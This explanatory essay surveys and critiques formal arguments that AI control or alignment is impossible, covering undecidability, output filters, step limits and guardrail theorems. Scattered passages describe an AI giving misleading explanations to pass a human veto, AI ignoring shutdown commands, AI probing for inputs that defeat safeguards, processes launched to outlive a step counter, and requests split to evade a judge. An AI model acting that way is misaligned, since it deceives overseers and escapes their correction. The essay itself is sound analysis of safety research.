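Yampolskiy writes that one argument would be enough and that he gives many in case some fail. That is a good strategy if the arguments are independent. If ten independent arguments each have a 20 percent chance of being right, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one is. But if all ten depend on the assumption that safety requires perfect control, and that assumption has a 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that at least one is right is at most 20 percent. Most of Yampolskiy's evidence depends on this assumption. He defends it by arguing that partial safety is meaningless when humanity's existence is at stake.

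In response to the objection about arbitrary programs, he accepts that researchers could in theory avoid Rice's theorem by designing a particular AI to be safe, but he doubts that they will. A leading machine learning conference attracts more than 10,000 people, and a safety workshop there perhaps 100. Even assuming that safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, he estimates a chance of about 9 percent that the first general AI will be designed for safety from the start. In the other 91 percent of cases, he says, people will face an "arbitrary AI".

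The estimate assumes that any attendee might build the first general AI, although large systems come from organisations that can assign safety staff. It also uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from Rice's theorem, because a system whose developers neglected safety may be very dangerous but is still one particular system. The estimate is a reason to worry about how companies develop AI.

Yampolskiy ends by quoting a caution from the computer scientist Richard Lipton. If someone proves that no method of a certain kind can solve a problem, Lipton advises looking harder at other methods. He complains that such proofs are often careless about whether they cover all possible methods.

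### The burden of proof

In the 2020 preprint, Yampolskiy wrote that computer scientists normally rule out that a problem is unsolvable before they invest resources in it. He found no proof or rigorous argument that people can control advanced AI. In the journal version, he put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that advanced AI is controllable, and ideally wanted a constructive proof, one that shows how to control it.

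This is a doubtful description of computer science. Researchers spent decades looking for a fast test for prime numbers that is always correct before three of them found one in 2002, and nobody had proved beforehand that such a test existed. In engineering, the proof that a problem can be solved usually comes with the solution. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, gives heavier-than-air flying machines as an example of something people might have declared impossible. He points out that such a declaration covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. He was not optimistic, however, and thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but that nobody will solve it in time.

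The absence of a proof that control is possible is also weak evidence, because for a long time nobody had a proof of impossibility either. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy also quotes, says that early failures to solve a problem reveal little about its difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility. He adds that such a proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems.

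The demand is more reasonable for a product than for research. People expect a drug company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. But the company does this by testing that drug, and it could never begin if it first had to prove that safe drugs are possible. Applied strictly, Yampolskiy's rule would stop the safety research that might produce the proof he asks for, yet he calls for more effort and funding for that research.

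Remmelt Ellen makes a more modest proposal in the essay *The Control Problem* (2023). The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had spent tens of millions of dollars on technical research that assumes a solution exists. Ellen suggests that, before spending hundreds of millions more, it could spend a few million investigating whether the problem is unsolvable. The proposal assumes only that both answers are possible and doesn't depend on who bears the burden of proof.

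### Five mechanisms of impossibility

Brcic and Yampolskiy's 2023 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys* sorts impossibility results by the mechanism behind them. The preprint's main table lists 44 results. In the counts below, two results with mixed classifications appear only under deduction.

- Deduction (15 results) covers limits on what one can establish with certainty by reasoning. Rice's theorem is an example.
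- Induction (13 results) covers limits on learning from a finite amount of experience. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, no method of guessing the next toss is better than any other. The theorems do not apply if the problems have some structure that an algorithm can use.
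- Indistinguishability (7 results) covers cases in which different causes produce the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants, even if one prefers simple explanations. Someone who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well.
- Tradeoffs (5 results) covers goals that nobody can achieve together. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can always combine people's rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
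- Intractability (4 results) covers problems that take too much time or memory. If five agents each choose among ten actions at each of four steps, there are 10^20 possible courses of events, far too many for a machine to judge one by one. A machine may not need to, since chess programs play well without examining every possible game.

The computability results are all in the deduction group, so they make up at most about a third of the list. Their actual share is smaller, because six of the group's 15 entries are general theorems of logic and computability that do not mention AI. The survey marks three others as unproven: that people cannot switch off an advanced agent, and Yampolskiy's own claims that AI is unexplainable and incomprehensible. It lists his unverifiability claim as proven and describes it as a corollary of Rice's theorem, although his regress argument for it does not use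 that theorem.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also add three results of their own, with proof sketches. The one most relevant to safety is about an AI that has to justify its decisions to a human who can veto them. Unless the human can follow the whole computation, several simpler explanations will fit the same decision. A dishonest AI can choose the explanation that makes a harmful decision look benign, and it will do this better the more it knows about the human. This plausibly describes how explanations can mislead, but it does not rule out checks that don't rely on the AI's explanation.

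Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude in their survey that nobody can have a "100%" guarantee of safety, partly because of the limits of deduction and partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. The second reason is much stronger because it applies even to programs that have been proved correct, as well as to physical structures such as bridges. The researchers think probabilistic guarantees are attainable but do not specify how high the probability should be.

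### Machines with needs of their own

Ellen's essay mainly presents an argument by his mentor, the systems theorist Forrest Landry. It would have the same force if the halting problem were decidable, because it concerns physics and evolution. Landry and Ellen define general AI as machinery that learns, and that maintains and replaces its own parts without human help. They argue that such machinery would eventually kill everyone, whatever goals its designers gave it:

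1. To keep its effects safe, the machinery has to detect what is happening around it, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with its goals, and correct its actions.
2. Every stage has limits. Sensors miss things, models leave things out, and small errors can grow into large ones. The machinery therefore cannot control most of its effects on the environment.
3. Some of the uncontrolled effects help the parts that cause them to survive and multiply. Over time those parts become more common, as in natural selection.
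4. The parts need different conditions from people. Making silicon chips, for example, involves temperatures above 1,400°C, while human bodies have to stay close to room temperature.
5. The environment therefore drifts towards conditions that suit machines and kill people.

Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years. The essay adds that trying to correct it could make it worse, because removing the harmful variants that people can detect leaves the undetectable ones to spread.

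A commenter on the essay found the scenario plausible but not logically necessary. The commenter argued that machines could use the rest of the solar system or live in symbiosis with biological life, and that the essay does not rule out a superintelligence keeping human-friendly values. Ellen replied that the argument is about selection among physical parts, so it does not depend on what the machines decide to do.

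That reply answers the point about values only if selection is stronger than control, which the argument does not establish. The second step shows that control is incomplete, but incomplete control can be enough, as when a thermostat keeps a room comfortable without controlling the path of a single air molecule. Ellen acknowledges that the question is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. Settling it would require estimates of how often copies of the parts vary, how quickly harmful variants spread, and how many the machinery catches. If the machinery can compare every new part with a fixed design and discard nearly all that differ, selection may have very few variants to act on. The essay gives no such estimates and leaves out the formal reasoning. The argument also does not apply to AI that depends on people to make its hardware.

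### Haider's five constraints

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment* (2024), Haider argues from five constraints that complete control of a superintelligence is impossible. Two of them are the "Disobey!" paradox, which Haider calls incompleteness, and Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, which Haider calls incomputability. Haider takes that proof to show that nobody can guarantee an AI will never do harm, which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves.

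Indeterminacy is the difficulty of writing down moral rules for every situation. A self-driving car may have to choose between hitting pedestrians and endangering its passengers, and moral theories disagree about what it should do. Indeterminacy is a serious problem if the goal is a machine that acts rightly in all cases, but it matters less for a guarantee against outcomes that nearly every moral theory condemns, such as human extinction.

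An incorrigible AI is one that may resist correction. Haider cites a simulation by Ryan Carey in which an AI ignores a command to shut down because its reward function does not properly encourage obedience. Haider also cites Soares and colleagues, who studied an AI designed to be indifferent to being shut down. Such an AI would have no incentive to preserve its off switch, so it might build successors that lack one. These examples show that particular designs fail, but Haider does not prove that all designs must.

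The fifth constraint, unverifiability, relies on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that any theory that contains enough arithmetic and can prove the statement "if A is provable in this theory, then A is true" can also prove A. Haider lets A be "this AI is safe" and argues that an AI cannot reliably prove its own safety, because the theory would prove A even if the AI were unsafe.

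But Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a theory from proving A. It only prevents the theory from proving "if A is provable, then A is true" when it can't prove A itself. An AI that can prove A directly doesn't need that conditional statement. If the theory proves A and A is false, the error is in the theory's axioms or its description of the AI. The theorem does make it difficult for an AI to approve a successor by trusting everything the successor will ever prove, which is close to an example Haider gives. It doesn't create this difficulty for an AI that proves a specific property of the successor's design.

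Haider advises giving up on perfect containment and putting resources into monitoring, human oversight and formal verification, because these can reduce the risk to a manageable level.

### Risk over an unlimited time

Yampolskiy collected his arguments in a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He does not think a manageable level of risk is enough. In 2026 he demanded a "perpetual safety machine" because small risks accumulate. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one within 200 years is about 87 percent, and it approaches certainty as the period grows.

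This conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying above some fixed level. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never reaches 2 percent, however long people use the system. Yampolskiy expects the risk to rise instead, because he thinks control declines as capability grows. He supports this with an illustrative curve he drew and an analogy to physics, neither of which is a measurement or a proof. How the risk changes depends on whether safety methods improve faster than AI systems become more dangerous, which computability theory cannot predict.

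## Undecidable alignment and machines built to halt, 2023 to 2026

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), a preprint by four computer scientists at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. Yampolskiy took the undecidability results as evidence that people cannot control advanced AI, but the preprint concludes that developers should build models that are aligned by design, starting with models that are certain to halt. *Scientific Reports* published a longer version in May 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

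### A judge for outputs

Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which means specifying the right goal, from inner alignment, which means that the system pursues the specified goal. Melo and colleagues set the outer problem aside by assuming that somebody has already written human values and preferences into a program J, the judge. J takes an input i and a model's output o, and returns 1 if o is an acceptable response to i and 0 otherwise. A model is aligned if J returns 1 for its output on every input.

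The judge must reject at least one input-output pair, since otherwise every model would pass. It must also accept at least one output for every input, since otherwise no model could always answer acceptably.

The paper describes a model that, like Cohen's virus, runs the supposed verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. It also sketches a reduction from the halting problem, similar to the containment proof but with a rejected output in place of harm. J rejects some output o⁻ on some input i⁻. For any program T and input x, one can write a model M that, on i⁻, runs T on x and outputs o⁻ if T halts. On every other input, M searches for an output that J accepts and returns it. M is then misaligned exactly when T halts on x, so a verifier that correctly judged every model would decide the halting problem.

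This version can count a model as aligned even if it never produces an output on some input. If that should count as a failure, alignment is still undecidable, because M can give an accepted output in place of o⁻, which makes it aligned exactly when T halts.

The blog post *The hard problem of hard alignment* describes a language model with the same design. The model simulates a Turing machine and writes one harmless sentence about each step, but writes a sentence advocating violence if the machine halts.

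Melo and colleagues acknowledge restating established theorems. They cite an earlier law journal article, *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable* (Brennan, 2023), which accepts that people can decide compliance for some systems and some inputs, but not always. Brennan asks whether the law could "fill the gap" and is not hopeful, partly because current legal proposals may themselves fail the ethical requirement of explicability.

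### Building from parts that halt

Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of models and operations proven to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This can produce infinitely many models that all have the property, without anyone having to check each one.

Combining components preserves halting, because a stack of network layers halts if each layer does. Alignment is harder to preserve. Suppose the judge accepts any output that differs from the input by at most 1. A component that adds 1 is aligned, but two of them in a row add 2, which the judge rejects. Designers therefore have to prove that each way of combining components preserves alignment. The paper leaves this proof for language models to future work.

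If a network always halts and its input has L bits, alignment is decidable, because one can run the network and the judge on each of the 2^L possible inputs. However, the number of inputs doubles with each added bit. At a billion inputs a second, checking every 40-bit input takes about 18 minutes, and checking every 100-bit input takes about 40 trillion years.

Some networks divide their inputs into regions and compute a simple linear formula within each one. Melo and colleagues suggest that an inspector could check these networks region by region rather than input by input. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the network's depth, and the method requires a judge simple enough to apply to an entire region.

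### An output filter

Their more practical proposal avoids checking the network in advance. A filter examines each output before releasing it:

1. Run the network on input i to obtain output o.
2. Run J on i and o.
3. If J accepts o, release it.
4. If J rejects o, release a substitute that J accepts.

The judge J accepts everything the filter releases, so the combined system is aligned whatever the network outputs. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the network, but it does assume that the network and the judge always halt and that an acceptable substitute output exists for every input.

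Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. Its training examples are labeled only 0 or 1, but it might output 1.3 for a new picture. Clipping every output to the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a number that can serve as a probability, but the network can still be wrong about the cat, because the judge in this example checks only the range.

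They compare the filter with Constitutional Classifiers, which are systems that detect and block harmful outputs from language models. These classifiers learn from examples what to block, so there is no proof that they will recognise every harmful output. The filter's guarantee is exact, but only relative to J, which nobody has written.

### Loops and step limits

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and stops when it produces an end token. It may never do so, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent adds another loop around the model, in which each output leads to an action and the action's result becomes part of the next input. Every pass through the model halts, but the agent may run forever. It may then never produce a final output for J to examine, and J's approval of single passes does not extend to the whole run.

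Some developers lengthen these loops on purpose. In a technique called budget forcing, software blocks a reasoning model from stopping and adds the word "Wait" so that the model explores further.

Melo and colleagues restore the guarantee with a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. No later input can take it out of that state. If an agent reads at most 20 bits at each of ten steps, for example, there are at most 2^200 possible sequences of inputs. An inspector could in principle check them all, using a judge that evaluates complete runs.

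The limit has to be the same for every input, so a proof that an agent always stops eventually would not be enough. The paper's claim that making halting decidable also makes alignment and other properties decidable is too strong. The railway software that Englert and colleagues described always stops, yet its safety is undecidable because its inputs can be any length. A fixed limit avoids this problem because it also limits how much input the program can read.

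Melo and colleagues also want the bound to be practical. They suggest something like 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000, with about 32 final states for specialists to examine. Even 2^80 is optimistic, because one computer checking a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years.

They also propose giving the system a reason to stop. Its utility would be R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that keeps rising with time and eventually exceeds every possible reward. These conditions do not guarantee halting. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10 and the cost rises towards 12 without reaching it. An agent that has achieved nothing after a very long time has a utility near −12 and could still raise it to about −2 by finishing, so it has a reason to keep trying. The exponentially growing cost that the paper also suggests avoids this problem. But unlike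 a counter outside the system's control, which works whatever the system is trying to do, the cost influences a system only if the system actually maximises this utility, and whether it does is the inner alignment problem again.

The counter stops only the processes it counts. If an agent launches a program on another computer before reaching its limit, that program can keep running after the agent halts.

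### What the judge would have to do

Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge, and they describe decidability as a starting point rather than a solution to alignment. Part of the difficulty is that the judge can itself face an undecidable problem. An AI coding assistant, for example, outputs programs, and a judge that accepted exactly the harmless ones would have to decide which programs do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this. Since the judge always halts, it must misjudge some programs, and at best its only mistakes are blocking harmless ones.

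Harm can also build up over outputs that are each acceptable, such as a thousand refunds that each stay below an agent's limit. The paper's definition allows the judge J to take context into account, so J could catch this if given the earlier outputs. But someone can split a dangerous request across several accounts, or several copies of the system can each contribute a harmless part. J would then need access to all the parts and would have to identify their combined effect.

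### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita of Jaume I University in Spain objects that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only moves the undecidability elsewhere. He makes this argument in Part I of his preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, posted in June 2026, using a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

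A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as towns and the roads that connect them. A first-order sentence makes a claim about the objects, such as "every town has a road to some other town". A computer can check any such sentence in a given finite structure by going through the objects. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. This result requires the language to contain at least one relation between pairs of objects.

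The proof is a reduction from the halting problem:

1. Given a Turing machine T, write a sentence S that describes a complete run of T. The objects represent moments in time and cells on the tape, and the relations record T's state, its position and the symbols on the tape.
2. S states that the run starts correctly, that every step follows T's rules, and that T has stopped at some moment.
3. If T stops, its run is finite, so some finite structure makes S true.
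4. If T never stops, there is no complete run to record, so no finite structure makes S true.
5. "Not S" is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when T runs forever. An algorithm that could always decide this would decide the halting problem.

No algorithm can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, for the same reason that none can list all the programs that never stop.

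Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as possible configurations of an AI's hardware and environment. He accepts that checking any single configuration is decidable, but points out that checking all of them is not. He thinks a general AI needs a guarantee that covers every configuration because it may modify itself into one that nobody has checked, a possibility he analyses separately in the preprint.

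### Who needs a guarantee for every finite structure

The theorem is correct, but a guarantee for every finite structure covers computers larger than the observable universe. A guarantee for every configuration up to a given size is decidable because there are finitely many cases to check. With one binary relation, there are 512 structures on three labelled objects and 2^100 on ten, so checking them all soon takes too much computation to be practical, although the question remains decidable. Physical computers have limited memory, and a fixed step limit restricts how much of it a program can use.

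Some designers want a guarantee without a size limit, such as the inventor of a network protocol who wants it to work for any number of computers. Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule this out, because it shows only that no single algorithm can handle every sentence, and particular sentences can still have proofs. For example, a short induction proves that every nonempty finite line of objects has a last one, although the infinite line of whole numbers does not.

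The output filter is a more relevant example. The proof that the judge J accepts everything the filter releases does not depend on the size of the network or of the computer's memory, so it holds for every finite configuration that runs the network, the judge and the filter correctly.

The reply thus again concerns a universal verifier. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that can check every specification, just as Rice's theorem rules out one that can check every program. The sentence S can describe any Turing machine, much as HaltHarm can run any Turing machine before doing harm. But a developer has only one specification to meet, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not show that this specification lacks a proof.

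### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma from these results, under which no verifier of general AI can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe system, a complete verifier approves every safe one, and a tractable verifier has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

No verifier that covers all finite structures can be both sound and complete, however long it runs. Exhaustive search is sound and complete for a single finite structure, so in that case the argument depends on how slow the search must be.

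P is the class of problems that algorithms can solve in tractable time, and PSPACE is the class they can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in P, and most researchers believe it also includes harder problems, but nobody has proved this. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that alignment specifications need a logical language that can express the hardest problems in PSPACE. If P and PSPACE differ, no tractable verifier can be right about every specification in that language, which is enough to establish the trilemma.

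The preprint also makes the stronger claim that some specifications have "no sub-exponential verification procedure" if P and PSPACE differ. This does not follow, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. For a problem of size n = 10,000, a method that takes n³ steps needs 10^12 of them, one that takes 2^√n needs about 10^30, and one that takes 2^n needs about 10^3010. If P differs from PSPACE, the hardest problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time method, but they might still have one that takes about 2^√n steps. Ruling that out requires a stronger assumption.

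The preprint also does not prove that safety specifications need such an expressive language. It uses chess to illustrate a problem that is finite but far too large to search. Proving that a program always plays perfect chess may well be hopeless, but if a filter checks each move against the rules, it is easy to prove that the program never makes an illegal move. How hard it is to verify an AI system likewise depends on what people want to prove about it.

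A conservative verifier escapes the trilemma by giving up completeness, so it can be both sound and fast.

### Hard problems without undecidability

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives a simpler reason why finite checks can be too slow. A tautology is a logical formula that is true whatever the values of its variables, such as "A or not A". For any formula, one can build a system that takes the variables' values as input, acts safely if they make the formula true, and does harm if they make it false. This system is safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology. A verifier that quickly and correctly judged all such systems could therefore recognise all tautologies quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

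Yao claims that this result also holds when people tolerate a small rate of error, but the proof requires the tolerance to be below the smallest possible non-zero error rate. For a system with 100-bit inputs, the tolerance must be less than one input in 2^100. Yao then applies the result to a tolerance of one in a billion, and states that this is below the threshold for any sufficiently complex system. This is backwards, because the threshold shrinks as systems become more complex, so a fixed tolerance eventually exceeds it.

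Tests can provide evidence about error rates of that size. Three billion random tests without a failure give about 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, if the tests resemble real use. Yao replies that a system making a thousand decisions a second would still fail about once every 11.6 days at that rate, and that a capable AI might seek out the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. The second point is a strong reason not to rely on random tests, but it does not prove that other verification methods must fail.

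The tautology result is one of five supposedly independent proofs that alignment is impossible. Another is meant to show that safe settings of a neural network have measure zero, so randomly chosen settings would have no chance of being safe. The proof sketch shows only that the boundary between safe and unsafe settings has measure zero. In Yao's simulation, about 186 of 50,000 random systems (0.372 percent) met the safety threshold. With an output filter, every setting of the network is safe by the judge's standard.

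Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, presents a trilemma that Gumbau Mezquita's preprint cites and tries to sharpen. It replaces completeness with generality, which means that the verifier approves every aligned system and that its certificate covers every possible input. Agarwal argues that any two of the three properties are achievable:

| Properties kept | Method | Property lost |
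|---|---|---|
| Soundness and generality | Check every region of a network's inputs | Tractability |
| Soundness and tractability | Check a limited range of inputs | Generality |
| Generality and tractability | Use a learned score as a substitute for alignment | Soundness |

One supporting argument is that a system's behaviour does not reveal its goals. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the network's internal activity but not its outputs. Agarwal infers that two networks with identical outputs on every input can differ in alignment, because they may act differently when conditions change. But changed conditions reach a network as new inputs, and the two networks would give identical outputs on those as well.

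The evidence cited for the claim that identical behaviour on all inputs can hide a difference in safety concerns systems that behave identically only during training. In one experiment, an agent was trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. It learned to run to the end instead of going to the coin, and the difference appeared only when conditions changed. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tests, but it does not show that the claim holds for systems that behave identically on all inputs.

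Agarwal also assumes that a fast verifier can learn about a system only by evaluating it on finitely many inputs. A verifier that reads the system's code can learn more, for example that a final step clips every output.

Agarwal concludes that limited or probabilistic guarantees remain possible. Yao offers three options: limit what AI systems can do, accept risks that nobody can rule out, or develop systems with constraints built in from the start. The third option resembles the approach Melo and colleagues published a month earlier, but their filter depends on a predefined specification, which Yao hopes to do without.

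## Gödel-style proofs about guardrails, trust and full alignment, 2025 and 2026

Three papers from 2025 apply incompleteness to the kinds of AI people now use: a model that may answer "don't know", a chatbot whose operator blocks certain prompts, and a group of chatbots that debate one another. Each paper uses theorems of logic or computability to draw a conclusion about what such systems can never do, but the theorems support some of these conclusions much better than others.

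### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define the properties strictly:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate. Their assumption may rest on a proof or on tests, and it may be mistaken.
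- A system has human-level reasoning if it can solve every instance of a task for which some human has a provably correct solution. A single instance that a human can solve and the system never can is enough to disqualify it.

Their main task is to determine whether a program always stops. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the AI system A itself always stops and gives the same answer each time.

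1. Write a program G that runs A on G's own text. If A answers "always stops", G loops forever. Otherwise G stops at once.
2. If A answered "always stops", it would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer about G.
3. G therefore stops. The answer "does not always stop" would also be wrong, so an accurate A has to say "don't know".
4. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G stops. That person has solved an instance that A cannot solve.

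The full proof drops both assumptions about A. Its version of G takes a program P and a record of A's run on P. If the record shows that A approved P, G runs P on the same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise G stops immediately. If A is accurate, every program it approves stops, so G always stops too. But if A approved G, then G's output on its own text and the record of that approval would have to equal "Not" followed by that same output, which is impossible.

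The person who trusts A has no insight that A lacks. Both can prove that G stops if A is accurate. Critics of Lucas's argument about minds and machines pointed to this kind of conditional. The person can also assume that A is accurate and announce that G stops. If A did the same, G would read A's answer and make it false. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from that of Lucas and Penrose and do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

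The paper's definition of human-level reasoning has the odd consequence that A can stop qualifying just because people start to trust it. If A is accurate but nobody trusts it yet, nobody can use this argument to prove that G stops. Once people trust A, they can solve the instance, so A no longer counts as human-level.

### What an accurate system loses

An accurate system works like a conservative verifier if its users treat "don't know" as a rejection. Panigrahy and Sharan extend their theorem to harm with a program that queries the system, A, about whether the program has some property, then does the opposite of what A answers. For example, the program could do harm if A calls it harmless and do nothing otherwise. An accurate A abstains, so these users do not run the program and it does no harm. The theorem therefore limits what an accurate system can do but does not imply that the system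 is dangerous. The title of an earlier version of the paper used "safe" instead of "accurate", which made the conflict sound more like one between ability and safety.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that a system might still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They also consider repairing the failure by training a new system A′ that gives the right answer about G. This works for G, but another program can call A′ and do the opposite of what A′ predicts. They suggest that programs that call the AI judging them may not be far-fetched once systems are general-purpose. Ordinary software already calls AI models, so such programs are easy to imagine, but it is harder to see why anyone would need one that does the opposite of what the AI predicts.

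Another version of the theorem applies even when time is limited. A program runs A to predict whether the program itself will still be running after a billion steps. If A answers "yes", the program stops at once, and otherwise it runs forever. If A answered "yes" after a thousand steps, the program would stop soon afterwards and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore run for almost a billion steps before answering, whereas someone who trusts A can work out in a few lines that the program will still be running. This gap remains if AI is restricted to machines that halt, but it is a gap in speed, because A can give the correct answer if it runs long enough.

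Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement of perfect accuracy. They let A answer at random, provided that its probability of answering "halts" is within 0.25 of the program's true probability of halting, and likewise for "does not halt". Their counterexample is a program that runs A on the program's own text many times to estimate how often A answers "halts". The program loops if the estimate is above 50 percent and halts otherwise. If A answers "halts" 80 percent of the time, the program almost always loops. If A does so 30 percent of the time, the program halts at least 99 percent of the time. Both errors are far larger than 0.25, so A can never answer "halts", even though the program nearly always does. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always abstain, which is slightly too strong, because a 10 percent chance of answering "does not halt" would also be within the permitted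 error.

### A theorem about guardrails

Guardrails are the filters, rules and monitoring that an operator puts around an AI model to block unwanted requests and behaviour. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) concludes that no set of guardrails can enforce a policy against every possible prompt. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes guidance on managing AI risks.

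In Vassilev's paper, a policy divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. A system is aligned if it processes the acceptable prompts and blocks the forbidden ones. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a claim only if the claim is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The main theorem is that for every checker there is some truth about the forbidden prompts that it cannot verify, whatever proof it receives. Vassilev infers that some prompts will get past any policy. The claim is only that such prompts exist, and Vassilev points out that the proof does not show how to construct one.

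The theorem is a version of Chaitin's result that a theory cannot prove that any string's complexity exceeds a certain bound. The unverifiable truth has the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. It is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, since adding harmless words to one gives a longer one. But if n is large and the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts, a search program like Chaitin's, shorter than n bits, would output that prompt and make the statement false.

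A guardrail has to recognise forbidden prompts, not measure how far they can be compressed. Suppose a shop wants to stop customers from giving its chatbot their card numbers, so its policy forbids every prompt that contains 16 digits in a row. There are infinitely many such prompts, and the theorem applies to them, but a simple scan blocks every one and lets all other prompts through. It therefore doesn't follow from the existence of unverifiable truths that every policy can be evaded.

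The proof even assumes that a perfect guardrail exists, because its search program goes through all the forbidden prompts up to a given length and so needs a way to identify them. Searching through all strings instead would repair the proof, but the result would still be only about compression.

Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of prompts and so can receive only finitely many different ones. A complete list of the forbidden prompts would in principle be a perfect guardrail, but it would be far too long to compile. A rule like the shop's covers every prompt without such testing, though Vassilev is right that no organisation could test them all.

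A valid impossibility result exists for policies that depend on what the system would go on to do. If an AI runs any program it is given, a guardrail that blocked every harmful request and no others would have to solve the halting problem, although a conservative guardrail, which also blocks some harmless requests, would not.

The policies that matter most to operators are also hard to enforce because they depend on the meaning of a request and the intention behind it, and nobody has an exact definition of either. Vassilev discusses this ambiguity and cites findings by Zou and colleagues that prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeed almost every time. These findings are much better evidence of unreliable guardrails on current models than the theorem is. They also support Vassilev's practical advice to keep searching for prompts that get through and to update the policy whenever one turns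 up.

### The claim that full alignment is impossible

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues go further in their 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, and claim that misalignment is inevitable. *PNAS Nexus* published a shorter version in April 2026 as *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. The preprint bases the claim on Turing's universality, Gödel's incompleteness and Chaitin's work on randomness, and the journal version adds computational irreducibility.

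In the argument from Gödel, an AI as general as a human must be able to run any program, so there are truths it cannot prove. When it encounters one, it has to rely on rules of thumb or outside information, which may lead to unpredictable behaviour. Any system built to control it would also be incomplete, so no finite hierarchy of controllers can guarantee alignment.

But an unprovable statement does not force a machine to behave unpredictably. A program can search for a proof for an hour and then print "don't know", and its designers can be sure it will do nothing worse. A controller also needs to prove only the truths on which safety depends.

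The formal proof, in the Supplementary Information of *Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, uses only the halting problem. It concerns convergence, meaning that an agent's output for each input eventually settles as the agent changes over time.

1. Take any Turing machine M and input x, and build an agent that simulates M on x as part of its internal processing.
2. While the simulation runs, the agent's outputs keep changing. If M stops, they settle on a constant value.
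3. The agent converges exactly when M stops on x, so no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it converges.

The reduction is correct, but it concerns convergence, which is different from alignment. An agent can converge on giving dangerous advice, and a harmless agent can fail to converge by alternating forever between "hello" and "good morning". The proof also does not determine whether any particular agent converges, so it cannot establish that misalignment is inevitable.

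Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues then infer that steering an AI is "equally impossible for exactly the same reason". But predicting what a system will do if left alone can be much harder than making it do something else. The agent in their own proof is a counterexample to their inference. A supervisor can stop its simulation of M after a thousand steps and make it repeat its last output from then on. This makes the agent converge without the supervisor having to find out whether M would have stopped.

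*Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, a summary from King's College London, the senior author's university, states the conclusion more cautiously. It describes "perfect guaranteed alignment" as impossible, which is weaker than the claim that every sufficiently general AI will be misaligned.

### Safety in numbers

Since they consider misalignment unavoidable, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose using it. They recommend an ecosystem of AI agents with deliberately different objectives, which they call artificial agentic neurodivergence. One agent might maximise good outcomes, another follow strict rules and a third seek the truth. The agents would compete and cooperate so that none could dominate, and those closest to human interests could help counter the others.

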